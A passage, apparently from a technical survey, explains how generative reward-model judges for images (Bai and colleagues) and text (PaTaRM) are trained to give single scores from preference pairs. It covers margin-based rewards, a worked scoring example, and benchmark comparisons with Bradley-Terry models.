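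The judge writes a checklist for an image, checks each item and gives a score from 0 to 10. It first learned this from about 48,000 scored examples. Then, for each of about 4,000 preference pairs, it judged each image eight times without seeing the other. Bai and colleagues first rewarded each judgement according to the Bradley-Terry probability implied by its score. As described earlier, this made the gaps between scores keep growing, but here the growth stopped when the scores reached the ends of the scale.

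Their replacement gives a judgement of the preferred image a reward of 1 if its score is more than a margin m above the rejected image's average score, and 0 otherwise. A judgement of the rejected image gets a reward of 1 if its score is more than m below the preferred image's average. Widening the gap beyond m does not increase the reward. The pair stage raised accuracy on edited images from 53.0 to 58.2%. On generated images, accuracy rose from 65.8 to 67.9% when pairs with equal scores were left out, but by only 1.1 points when each tie counted as half right.

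Ties are a problem for the single-score judge, as order is for the comparison judge. Before any training, the same model gave equal scores to 56.6% of the pairs of generated images, and training reduced that to 20.7%. The trained judge improved several image generators, but Bai and colleagues didn't train any generators with comparison rewards, so their results don't show which kind of reward works better.

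*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) had already used a similar method for text. Its judge reads a prompt and one response, adds a few criteria of its own to a fixed list for the type of task, and gives a score. The judge is trained on preference pairs.

1. The judge scores the preferred response several times and the rejected response several times, always separately. Suppose the scores are 9, 8, 6 and 5 for the preferred response and 7, 6, 4 and 3 for the rejected one. The averages are 7 and 5.
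2. Each score for the preferred response earns a reward if it is above 5, the other response's average. The reward is 1.2 for a lead of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger lead, so the four scores earn 1.4, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.
3. Each score for the rejected response earns a reward in the same way if it is below 7. These four earn 0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4.
4. GRPO makes the judgements with higher rewards more likely.

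This stage trains the judge without target scores. Adding one point to all eight scores wouldn't change any reward, so the pairs leave the same offset undetermined as the Bradley-Terry loss does. Only the written criteria and the judge's earlier training tie the scores to a scale. In that earlier training, the judge learned from written evaluations and scores that a 72-billion-parameter model had produced for 17,800 other pairs. The method therefore doesn't rely on pairs alone, though it does avoid the need for human ratings.

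The size of the reward mattered too. The 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training when every correct judgement received the same reward of 1.3. Bai and colleagues also used a flat reward but don't report a collapse, so a flat reward doesn't always cause one.

Jian and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on the same preference data. They tested both kinds of model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which includes responses written in different styles.

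| Model | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 14B | RM-Bench, 8B | RM-Bench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 78.1 | 81.9 | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Bradley-Terry | 86.3 | 89.9 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| PaTaRM | 84.3 | 87.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 |

The Bradley-Terry models did better on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench they scored slightly below the untrained judge. PaTaRM's lead on RM-Bench was largest on the hardest comparisons, at 74.7 to 56.2 for the smaller models. The training method may not explain all of this lead, because PaTaRM also had information from the larger model's written evaluations that the Bradley-Terry models lacked.

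PaTaRM's advantage in choosing responses depended on which model wrote them. When the 8-billion-parameter models each picked the best of eight answers from Qwen3-4B, PaTaRM's choices won 20.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model's won 14.7%, barely more than the 14.2% for random picks. With answers from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, both won about 59.9%. PaTaRM also trained better policies than an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, but the two reward models had different training data. Each training step was about 25% slower with PaTaRM than with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, because PaTaRM writes evaluations.

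Jian and colleagues trained their judge to score responses one at a time, but they also tested it with both responses shown at once, without further training. Its RewardBench score rose from 84.3 to 87.0 for the smaller model and from 87.2 to 89.7 for the larger one.

*IRPM* (2026) likewise trains judges to score single responses from preference pairs. Developers can also use each format for a different job. The production system in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) uses single scores for training and both single scores and comparisons for evaluation, where there are fewer responses to judge and the extra work of comparing them matters less.
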